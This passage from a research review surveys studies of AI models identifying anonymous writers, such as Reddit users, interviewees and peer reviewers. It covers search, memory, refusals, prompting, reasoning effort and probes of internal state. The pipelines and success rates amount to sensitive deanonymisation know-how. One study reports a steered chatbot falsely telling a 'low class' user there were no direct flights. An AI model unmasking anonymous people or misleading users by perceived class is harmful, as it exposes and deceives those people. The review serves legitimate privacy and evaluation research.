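Wen and Li wanted interviews that resembled Anthropic's but came with reliable information about who each interviewee was. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people take questions about their lives and work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote an imaginary interview for each person based on facts from their public web pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges correctly distinguished these interviews from real ones only 49.3% of the time.

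The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings. Every model that could search used the same search service and was limited to ten searches per interview. The five best combinations identified 47.0–48.3% of the people. This measure is more lenient than top-1 accuracy because a model could suggest several names and needed only one to be right.

Some of that success came from memory. Without search, three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the people. One of them, Kimi K3, often put the right name into a search query before any result had mentioned it. When the researchers repeated those interviews without search, it still got 81% of them right, compared with 25% of the interviews where the name had first appeared in a search result. A score with search can therefore include many people the model recognized from memory.

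For the rest, the hard part was getting the right name into the search results. Once it appeared there, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best combination found it for only 53% of the interviews.

Removing search also made a model's confidence less reliable. With search, 99% of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's most confident suggestions were correct, compared with 55% without it.

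### Are these people unusually easy to find?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. Recall was 67% on Hacker News, but in their smaller Reddit tests it was 52% for 25 academics and 25% for 36 people discussing software careers.

The gap is larger for interviews. The best systems identified 48% of Wen and Li's simulated interviewees, who had all publicised themselves, but only 3.4% of Anthropic's real interviewees yielded a confirmed match. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the real interviews were tested with a smaller model and a much stricter rule for counting a match. Results also varied by occupation: averaged over the 15 combinations, confident suggestions included the right name for 51% of the simulated professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's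 field, university and papers are all in public indexes and together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits.

Lermen and colleagues argue that their systems should make false guesses no more often about ordinary users than about the people they tested. Even if that is true, precision would fall in a group with fewer identifiable people, and so would the precision of Fable 5.2's confident answers.

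Many anonymous accounts may have no match to find. If π is the share of accounts that do have one, then

precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here R is the share of matchable accounts that the system matches correctly, W is the share it matches wrongly, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it still gives a name. Lermen and colleagues estimated these rates by splitting Reddit users' histories in two and adding 5,000 users with no match. They report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match.

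That result requires F to be at most about one in a million, which a test on 5,000 unmatchable accounts cannot establish. One false guess among the 5,000 would have put precision at about 4%, so the system must have made none at the chosen cutoff. The true value of F could still be several in 10,000. The researchers warn that the estimates are noisy when matches are this rare.

### Anonymous peer review

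Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's author from five candidates using only the title and abstract, without searching. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the right person first 42% of the time when the other four worked on similar topics and 69% of the time when they were random researchers, so much of its success comes from knowing which topics researchers work on.

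Twenty researchers who tried the harder version were right 11% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing. They ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. If they simply hadn't known the answers, they would have scored close to chance. They may have given several candidates the same score, with ties then broken against the true author. The model's lead over chance is therefore more trustworthy than its lead over these researchers.

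Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tried to unmask reviewers instead. Their system takes an anonymous review and looks for the reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 candidates. Fixed measures of similarity in content and style first produce a shortlist of 20, which a language model then scores. The researchers tested it on 298 signed reviews with the signatures removed, changing only the model:

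| Model scoring the shortlist | Right paper ranked first |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% |
| Highest possible score | 67.4% |

The maximum is 67.4% because the right paper was missing from the other shortlists. As with unreliable questionnaires, this ceiling could look like a plateau in ability. (Opus 5.5 also declined to make 9% of the comparisons, which probably lowered its score.)

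The shortlist also narrows the gap between models. When Luna and Astra scored every candidate directly on 20 of the reviews, Luna ranked the right paper first for 20% and Astra for 70%. With the shortlist, Luna's figure rose to 50% and Astra's to 75%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a well-designed system can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage.

### Comparing results from different years

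A better search engine can raise a score as much as a better model can. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 830 difficult research questions unrelated to identifying people. It replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and tested each model with each of two search tools.

| Model | Older search tool, matching words | Newer search tool, matching meaning |
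|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

If someone had tested GPT-4.1 with the older search tool one year and GPT-5 with the newer one the next, the score would have risen by 55 points. The search tool would account for 14 to 21 of those points, depending on whether one counts the change of tool or the change of model first. Tests on the live web rarely allow this breakdown, because search companies change their products without publishing the details.

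Reasoning effort also affects how many people a model identifies. In Wen and Li's test, GPT-5.6 Terra identified 38.9% of people with reasoning switched off and 48.1% at its highest effort. The older GPT-5 Mini identified 38.7% at high effort, so a comparison that ignored effort could hide the difference between the two models.

The web also changes. Li points out that some of the interviewed scientists described unpublished work and will become easier to identify once their papers appear. A later test could therefore identify more of them using the same model and search engine.

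Over a few months, such drift may be small. Li and colleagues had three models try to identify people from 17 transcripts each in April or May, and again in July. Between those dates, the outcome changed for one, one and two of the 17, compared with none, one and two when they repeated the test on the same day. But much of this consistency may come from the models failing each time. The researchers had rewritten these transcripts to hide who was speaking, and in their main test the same models identified people from only three to six of 53 transcripts rewritten in the same ways.

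Results from the live web are still useful for tracking risk, since they show what someone could do with the tools available at the time. To track the models' own ability, researchers must keep the rest of the system fixed. On 143 of Wen and Li's interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 86% without reasoning and 95% with it. Both used the same search service, so the gain comes from the models, although GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time. The percentages are also inflated, because the researchers chose interviews in which at least one system had already identified the person. Anyone who adds a new model next year will have to rerun the old ones, since the search service and the web will have changed.

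A test with no web access avoids this problem. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used anonymous film ratings that Netflix released for a competition. Given a few of a person's ratings, with errors added, a model had to find that person among 1,000 users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for a specialised method from 2008 and 53% for Claude 4.5, whose results varied widely between samples. Researchers could test every new model on the same records, but GPT-5 already scores 99% with eight ratings, so only the versions with very few ratings leave much room for improvement.

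## Recognising a known writer and inferring facts about an unknown one

A new model that identifies more authors than its predecessor may have been trained on more of their writing, or it may be better at using the clues in a text. The difference matters most to people who have published nothing, because training a model on more of other people's work will not help it identify them.

The argument that wider reading explains most of the progress has four steps:

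1. A model can name only people it has read something by or about.
2. Among those people, it more often names the ones it has read more about.
3. The reading itself makes the difference, and not something that tends to go with it, such as a distinctive style.
4. Newer models name more people because they have read more.

The evidence is strong at the top of this list and weak at the bottom.

### Accuracy and exposure

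Developers of frontier models do not publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues used stand-ins for a model's exposure to each person's writing. For Reddit users, they counted each person's posts and comments in the same subreddit between June 2025 and May 2026, the last year of Fable 5.2's training data.

| Posts and comments in the year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
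| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fiction writers' prominence was measured by the number of ratings their books had on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 4% of the stories by people with no Goodreads profile, 50% of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by people with more than 10,000.

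The few correct answers at the low end don't show that a model can name someone whose writing was absent from its training data, because these people may have written elsewhere. A user who is inactive in one subreddit may post often in another, and a writer without a Goodreads profile may have stories in online magazines.

The pattern could partly have causes other than how much of a writer's work the model has read. Regulars write a large share of a forum's comments, so a model that had learned only their usernames would do best by guessing those names, and it would be right more often about regulars than about anyone else. Famous novelists may also have more distinctive styles than beginners.

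### What familiarity ratings add

Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. They averaged two answers to get a *familiarity rating*. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. In the five repeated runs on Reddit comments, it was right every time for 93% of comments by the users it rated highest and 0.4% of comments by users it rated 0.

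Opus 5.5's rating of an account predicts whether it can identify the account better than posting activity does. In a random pair of one account it can identify and one it can't, the identifiable account has the higher rating 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17–56% of those it rated at least 1.5 and at most 14% of the others. Guessing the most active regulars would not produce that gap.

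Comparing a model's ratings with its own guesses could be circular, because a model that produces a username easily for any reason may both rate it as familiar and guess it. But one model's ratings also predict another model's accuracy. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 40 of the 71 stories by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated at least 1.5, and for only one of the other 135. The ratings therefore reflect something about the writers, most likely how much public text there is by and about them.

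The researchers counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. This count had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the share of the person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The correlation was 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations. All three are weak predictors, but presence on the web predicts identification better than academic standing does.

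A low rating does not guarantee anonymity. Stevens found that Claude named him from his writing even though it said it did not know who he was. Of Argon's 126 correct answers on Reddit, 70 were for accounts it had rated below 1.5.

A high familiarity rating also does not guarantee identification. Opus 5.5 rated 385 of 565 Reddit accounts as familiar but identified only 166 of those from real comments. Desai and colleagues then gave it just the username and subreddit for each account, had it write two comments in that user's style, and asked it who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts it had identified before, but for only 4% of the rest. The model may know little more than the name for many accounts, while for others it has learned enough about how the person writes to imitate them. Only the model judged the imitations,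 so a human reader might not find them convincing.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills argues that models attribute a style to the best-known writer in its niche. Mills has blogged for over ten years, but Claude failed to name Mills from a full post that accidentally included the blog's title. A reader with hundreds of pages of technical writing online replied that Opus 4.7 was hopeless at identifying their travel writing, even when told their academic field. A model trained on someone's work in one genre may not recognise them in another, although Opus 4.7 did recognise Piper from a film review.

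### Matching a new text to a person

The texts in these tests were private or new, so exposure alone was not enough for the model to name the writer. It had to connect a text it had never seen with a person it had read about. Several experiments show which clues allow it to do that.

A paper's subject is one clue to who wrote it. In the test on 34 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for about half from the title and abstract, and for eight more from the full text. But the prompts also differed. With keywords or an abstract, the prompt asked who worked on the problem and specified that it was not asking who wrote the paper, whereas the full-text prompt asked who the authors were. The change in question may explain some of the eight extra identifications, so the test gives only a rough idea of how much the body of a paper adds.

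Citations are a more direct clue. Only 7% of the journal reviews cited the reviewer's own work, but those reviews account for about a quarter of the reviewers Fable 5.2 named. For papers, the model named an author 72% of the time when the authors cited themselves and 42% of the time when they did not. Even when a citation includes the reviewer's name, the review may cite several other people, so the model still has to infer which one is the reviewer.

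The rewriting experiment shows how much identifying a writer depends on wording. Opus 5.5 rated all six volunteer reviewers as familiar, yet it lost more than half its accuracy on their reviews once Argon had disguised their style. By contrast, for 34 stories by fiction writers it rated very familiar, it named the right author for 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. Presumably a famous author's themes and plots are enough to identify them, while many reviewers might raise the same objection to a paper.

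Opus 5.5 named an author for 73% of the papers that Pangram classified as human-written, 25% of those it classified as mixed, and 10% of those it classified as AI-written. Losing the authors' own wording probably explains little of this gap, because Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers barely fell when Argon rewrote them. The gap may instead arise because researchers who have AI write their papers are less well known, or because the AI also chose what to say.

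### Recognising other AI models

The same researchers asked models to identify AI writers, which allows a cleaner test of exposure because release dates are public. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, then asked five models to name the writer of each text without giving them a list of candidates.

| Model naming the writer | Right lab, all texts | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Exact model |
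|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 60% | 99.8% | 35% | 11% |
| Opus 5.5 | 50% | 98% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45% | 98% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 59% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11% | 29% | 0.1% | 0% |

The web contains a lot of text by models from the three big labs, so the high scores for those labs fit the exposure account. But the 99.8% overstates Fable 5.2's ability, because the model also named these labs for many texts by others. Its "Anthropic" answers were right 51% of the time, and its "OpenAI" answers were right 39% of the time.

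Success at naming the exact model that wrote a text depends heavily on how long that model has been public. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from 24 models released in 2026. Fifteen of those 24 came out after Fable 5.2's training data ends, so it had no chance to learn their names. The other nine are better evidence that time in public matters, because their names could have been in the data but their writing had had little time to spread. Fable 5.2 got at most one of their roughly 670 texts right.

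It could still match new models to families it knew. It named the right lab for every text by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after its training data ended. Similarly, when Opus 4.7 could not name an obscure writer among Piper's friends, it guessed better-known members of the same circle.

The wrong answers also show that the models were picking up on style. Fable 5.2 named the Chinese lab Moonshot for 93% of texts by its model Kimi K2.5, but attributed nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3 to Claude and none to Moonshot. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. When Desai and colleagues compared the texts by counting common words and punctuation, Kimi K3 was also closest to a Claude model. Across the writers from outside the big three labs, models answered "Claude" more often when these counts were closer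 to Claude's relative to GPT's, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Models therefore compare a new text with styles they know, and when they have not learned a writer's style, they name a writer with a similar one.

### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

In The Argument, Piper gives good reasons to doubt that models' explanations can settle the question. ChatGPT explained its answer on the college essay by saying that the writer would clearly end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Few readers would conclude that from a page about a school debate unless they already had Piper in mind.

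Desai and colleagues asked the model for its evidence before the name, so it did not make up those explanations after answering. The explanations may still not describe how the model found the name. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can help a model recall a fact without being deductive or making sense to a person. Writing down that a reviewer uses British spelling might help the model recall the right name even if the spelling rules out few candidates.

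The check of factual claims does not resolve this, partly because it covered little of what the models wrote. Their 20,000 explanations contained 107,645 observations but only 8,448 claims about facts outside the review. Argon also checked some of its own claims. The check found few errors, but this does not show that the models used the facts they cited.

Models in ordinary chats may be less careful. One writer who commented on Stevens's post said that Claude kept crediting them with writing about topics they were fairly sure they had never covered. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A false claim in a model's explanation is therefore a reason to distrust the name it gives as well.

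A better test of whether a clue matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this in a related task, in which the model judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was too old to be AI-written. The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned one. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose or the ideas changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. Opus 5.5 apparently didn't need the date for most of these verdicts, though the date could still have been one of several sufficient clues. The date may also sometimes mislead the model. When Opus 5.5 used this argument about AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

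In the same task, pairs of models reached the same verdict at least 96% of the time and mostly cited the same evidence, but they often differed on which piece was decisive. They may have relied on different clues, or the choice of a decisive clue may be partly arbitrary.

A model's explanation can still help a reader judge whether to trust the name it gives. On ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier research, and less often when the explanation relied on the layout of the review form.

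### Reading more, recalling better or inferring better

Most of this evidence compares one model's results across different writers. It shows that a model identifies people who appear often in its training data, but not that the next model improves because it is trained on more text.

One way to compare two models is to split each one's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = share of texts by known writers × accuracy on those + share by unknown writers × accuracy on those

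Desai and colleagues' figures for Reddit allow this for two models, counting a rating of at least 1.5 as "known":

| Model | Comments by known users | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 32% | 44% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7% | 66% | 6% | 10% |

Each model rated its own familiarity with the users. If those ratings are comparable, Opus 5.5's whole lead comes from knowing more users. If Argon knew as many and kept the same accuracy in each group, it would score 25%. But Argon may have used a stricter standard for calling a user familiar. Its "known" group would then contain only the easiest cases, which would raise its accuracy on that group.

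Posting activity is a fairer measure because it is the same for every model. Fable 5.2 named 1.8 to 1.9 times as many users as Opus 5.5 at every level of activity above zero, including among the most active users, whose comments were most likely to be in both models' training data. Fable 5.2 may have been trained on more of those comments, memorised more of them, or been better at matching a comment to a user. Its higher reasoning effort may also have contributed. These results cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

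Research on factual memory suggests that models can store facts they cannot always recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, could not recall between a quarter and a third of them.

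Recall of stored facts was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63% of those from the least visited. A model could likewise have stored information about a little-known writer but fail to recall it.

Models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source had presented two things, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. This fits the ICML result, in which a list of candidates raised Fable 5.2's accuracy. Some of the reviewers it missed without the list may have been people it had learned about but failed to recall. A later model could name them through better recall alone, without training on more text or interpreting the clues better.

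Scattered reports from users also suggest that recognising a writer depends on more than the text a model was trained on. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer said that Claude had been able to name them since Opus 4.5, though not consistently. Another participant found that performance on a small set of samples had got worse since Opus 4.7. A later model is unlikely to have been trained on less text, so one of them blamed the later stages of training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. They suggested comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, which would hold the pretraining data fixed.

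### What this means for unknown writers

The improvement in newer models poses little risk to someone with no public writing if it comes mainly from containing more information about particular people. If it comes mainly from better use of clues, newer models should also be getting better at inferring a stranger's age, region or occupation. These causes overlap, since training on more text about a city or profession helps a model make inferences about anyone in it.

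Tests on recruited authors could tell these explanations apart. *Truesight* proposes paying people whose writing was never in the training data to write several short texts each, and testing public authors separately. The recruits could state their age, region and job, so the tests would not rely on labellers' guesses. A model cannot name the recruits from memory, but it can try to infer facts about them, or to match an unsigned text to its author when the prompt includes a signed sample by each recruit.

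| What newer models mainly do better | Naming published writers | Matching recruits' texts to samples | Inferring facts about recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know more about particular people | Improves | Little change | Little change |
| Recall people they already know | Improves, especially without a list | Little change | Little change |
| Use clues in the text | Improves | Improves | Improves |

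Asking models the same questions about both groups would also show how much recognition contributes to guesses about age or region. Suppose that between an older model and a newer one, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% for public authors and from 70% to 75% for recruits. Better inference would then account for about 5 of the 15 points, and recognition for the other 10.

That calculation assumes attributes are equally easy to infer from both groups' writing. Practised writers may reveal more or less about themselves, so both groups should write on the same subjects and at the same length. Recruits would also have to write without AI help, which is hard to guarantee when Pangram classifies about half of recent journal reviews as AI-written. The texts would also have to stay out of later models' training data, or the recruits would gradually become known writers too.

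## What a model can infer and what it shows

A test score depends on what a model can infer from a text and on how much of that it puts in its answer. A model that could identify a text's writer may refuse to, or may answer before it has reasoned for long enough. *Ability* here means a model's accuracy under the best conditions a tester could arrange. The gap between a model's ability and its score on a given test depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompt, settings and answer format used to draw out that ability.

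A change in this gap can look like a change in ability. Suppose that two successive models could each name the writer of 50% of the texts in a test. The older model refuses to answer for 40% of the texts and the newer one for 5%, and both refuse as often on texts they would get right as on the others. Then

score over all texts = share of texts answered × accuracy on those

Suppose an older model answers 60% of prompts and a newer one answers 95%, and each is right in half of its answers. The score rises from 30% to 47.5% with no change in ability. Refusals can also hide a real gain. If ability rose from 50% to 70% while refusals rose from 5% to 35%, the score would fall from 47.5% to 45.5%.

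Leaving out the refused texts gives the correct 50% for both models, but only because the refusals in this example are random. If nothing is known about the refused texts, each model might have got all of them wrong or all of them right. The older model's ability could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the newer one's from 47.5% to 52.5%, so ability could have risen, fallen or stayed the same from one model to the next.

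### Refusals

A single model's refusal rate can vary widely with how it is accessed. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same 1,258 Reddit comments through two routes. It gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application, and for 14 through the API, which they used for their main results.

They then tested two prompts on 500 of the comments. With the short prompt, they asked the model only for the username and a confidence level. With the full prompt, from the main study, they also asked for a list of evidence and told the model to give its best answer even when unsure.

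| Prompt and route | Names given | Right names | Right, as a share of all 500 | Right, as a share of names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 4% | 65% |
| Short, API | 296 | 157 | 31% | 53% |
| Full, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 29% | 50% |
| Full, API | 480 | 181 | 36% | 38% |

The model and the comments are the same in every row. Counted over all 500 comments, its score rises eightfold from the first row to the last. Counted over the names it gave, its score falls from 65% to 38%. (The sample includes extra comments by users Fable 5.2 knows well, so these figures are higher than they would be for the full set.)

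The two ways of counting disagree because the refusals were not random. With the full prompt, switching from Claude Code to the API produced 189 more names, but only 36 were right, so Fable 5.2 had mostly refused where it would have been wrong. It had also held back names it could give, since in the first row it failed to name the writers of at least 159 comments that it attributed correctly in the last row.

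Of the model's 199 refusals with the full prompt in Claude Code, 185 cited the harm of naming the wrong person. It is unclear why how the model is accessed matters so much, since the researchers had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account holder's email address.

Some replies that name nobody are still correct about the text. For journal reviews, about half of these replies described the review as written or assisted by AI, and Pangram classified 93% of those reviews as AI-written. Counting such replies as refusals would mistake a correct observation for unwillingness to answer.

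### Base models and assistants

Assistant training could widen the gap by teaching a model to be cautious, or by making it worse at the task. There is little evidence about authorship, and most of it is anecdotal.

The blogger dynomight asked ten assistant models who had written an unpublished post. Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly, while five others named Scott Alexander, a much better-known blogger. A reader then pasted the post into the base model of Llama 3.1 405B, added the word "Author:", and got "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The name was right except for the extra i's, which the blog's old subscription form had also used.

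This is an anecdote about one post, and the base model and the assistants differed in more than their training. The ten assistants did not include the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, and they answered a question, while the base model continued a document. The misspelling suggests that the format mattered. If the subscription form appeared under the blog's posts in the training data, "Author:" at the end of a post is a good cue for a model predicting the next text. An assistant might do better if it had to copy out the post and continue it, a trick that dynomight has used to improve assistants' chess. janus's result with Gwern's comment is also an anecdote and did not include an assistant for comparison.

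Huang and colleagues provide a measured comparison of a base model with its own assistant version, for a small model called DeepSeek LLM 7B:

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the same author in the top five | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Error rate for verification | 10.5% | 12.8% |

The test did not require either version to name an author, so refusal to answer cannot explain the difference. In this pair, assistant training seems to have slightly reduced the model's ability to match texts by author. The result does not show how often either version would name someone when asked, and larger models may behave differently.

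### Open questions, fixed options and probabilities

Changing the form of the answer can also reduce the effect of refusals. *Truesight* argues that models may have learned in training that it is rude to announce people's demographics, and recommends making the models choose from fixed options or reading the probabilities they assign to each option.

Suppose a test asks where a writer comes from. The model's probabilities for its reply are 70% for declining to guess, 20% for "Britain", 6% for "Ireland" and 4% for "Australia". (These figures are invented.) Asked an open question, the model will most likely decline. If it has to choose one of the three countries, it will probably choose Britain. A tester who can see the probabilities can also calculate how strongly the model favours each option once declining is ruled out:

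P(option, given that it answers) = P(option) / total probability of all the options

For Britain, this is 20% / 30%, or 67%. The dating-profile test used probabilities this way, so its results could include Brier scores.

Each format measures something slightly different. Fixed options raise the score expected from guessing, here to 33%, and the list itself can contain useful information. A list helped GPT-4 by 5 points with native languages and Fable 5.2 by 21 points with conference reviewers. A model can easily recall Spanish without a list, but it may well fail to recall a particular researcher. Calderon and colleagues found that reversing a question made it harder in open form but not in multiple-choice form, which shows that an open question can miss knowledge even when the model does not refuse to answer.

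A model can also state an attribute that it has not inferred from the text. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models assign a gender or race to someone whose question contains no demographic clues. Any such answer comes from the model's assumptions about who asks that kind of question. Forcing a choice makes this worse, because the model has to guess even when it has no evidence. The guess will often be right if one group is common in the sample.

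The rest of the prompt also affects accuracy. On the related task of detecting AI-written text, Desai and colleagues found that asking for observations before the verdict raised accuracy. For texts in which an AI had worded a person's ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at judging where the ideas came from rose by more than 10 points. *Truesight*, an essay with no results of its own, recommends trying several prompts and option orders and reporting how much the results vary. Probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models, so testers often have to use forced choice.

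### Reasoning effort

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Desai and colleagues varied it on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, which they grouped by each model's own familiarity ratings. The last three columns give the change in percentage points from each model's lowest effort to its highest.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, low | Fable 5.2, high | Fable 5.2, maximum | Change, Fable 5.2 | Change, Opus 5.5 | Change, Gemini 4 Argon |
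|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 8% | +8.0 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| A little | 8% | 18% | 38% | +35.8 | +21.4 | +12.4 |
| Moderate | 70% | 71% | 85% | +11.9 | +14.5 | +6.8 |
| High | 88% | 90% | 89% | −1.4 | +11.8 | +11.0 |

All three models improved most on accounts that were slightly familiar to them. Fable 5.2 did not improve on its most familiar accounts, perhaps because it already identified about 90% of them at low effort. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified fewer of theirs at low effort and improved by 11 or 12 points.

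The largest gain, 35.8 points for Fable 5.2, is based on only 19 little-known accounts with valid answers at both effort levels, so it is equivalent to about seven accounts. These runs also went through Claude Code, where the model refuses far more often. The changes in the table are measured on the same accounts at both effort levels, so accounts that drop out at one level cannot create a false gain. The remaining accounts may still be unrepresentative, since they exclude any for which the model refused at either level. Across all the accounts with which Fable 5.2 had some familiarity, the gain was 11 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 16).

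Desai and colleagues compare this pattern with research on factual recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most-visited. Models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without reasoning, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model retrieve information it has already stored.

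Gekhman and colleagues investigated how this happens, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. The questions were mostly simple ones that need no chain of deductions. They found two mechanisms:

- **Extra computation.** A model does more processing with every token it produces. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, although the repeated words contained no information. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made its answers worse.
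- **Related facts.** Recalling one fact can make another easier to recall. The researchers took the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning.

To identify an author, a model might write that a comment is about compilers, then recall a related project, then recall the username of someone who often discusses it. Neither study tested this. More reasoning could also help a model weigh the clues in the comment, and the Reddit results don't distinguish that from better recall. Testing models on the age or region of unknown writers, at several levels of reasoning effort, would better distinguish the two explanations.

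Higher effort does not guarantee that a model reasons in the most useful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and found that by default they do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Further training improved their recall. A developer could therefore raise a new model's score by increasing the default effort or training it to reason better when recalling facts.

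### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for an attribute in its internal state without relying on its answer. They usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the attribute from that state.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model, to build a chatbot that displayed what it appeared to infer about the user's age, gender, education and social class. They trained and tested probes on 13,900 conversations in which models played users with assigned attributes. The researchers added the start of a sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and a probe predicted the attribute from the 5,120 numbers that represented the last token.

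The researchers also trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message, and used both sets to change how the model represented the user. For example, to make the model treat someone as wealthier, they pushed its internal state in the direction the probe associated with wealth. They counted a change as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers came from which setting, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

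| | Age | Gender | Education | Social class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first set | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy, second set | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Success at changing answers, first set | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success at changing answers, second set | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some of the changes were troubling. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

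The first set of probes was better at reading every attribute but worse at changing the model's answers. To read an attribute, a probe needs only a pattern that correlates with it. If a conversation mentions homework, the model's internal state will reflect that, and a probe can use it to predict that the user is a child even if the model never infers the user's age. The model may also represent the user's age in several places and use only some of them when it writes an answer.

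The high accuracy may come largely from the text itself. Garg found that a classifier that counted short runs of words in the same conversations, with no access to the model, scored 92–98%. All the first-set probes scored within that classifier's margin of error. The invented users had instructions to reveal the attribute, so the conversations were too easy to show whether the model had made its own inference about the user. As with the imaginary encyclopedia, the changed outputs are stronger evidence, though they do not show how much the model relies on those directions when nobody intervenes.

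*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used conversation datasets with information about the users' demographics. Its probes generally did better than random guessing and always choosing the most common answer, but only in some of the models' later layers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses a model's internal state into 128 numbers about the user. Probes on those numbers predicted user attributes almost as well as probes on the full state, and changing the numbers altered the models' behaviour more reliably than changing the full state did, so the method comes closer to the information the model uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a small puzzle-solving network, however, found that the directions identified by ordinary probes had no special role in the network's computation.

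*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) turns the difference between internal state and answer into a measurement, for questions about cause and effect:

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no probabilities

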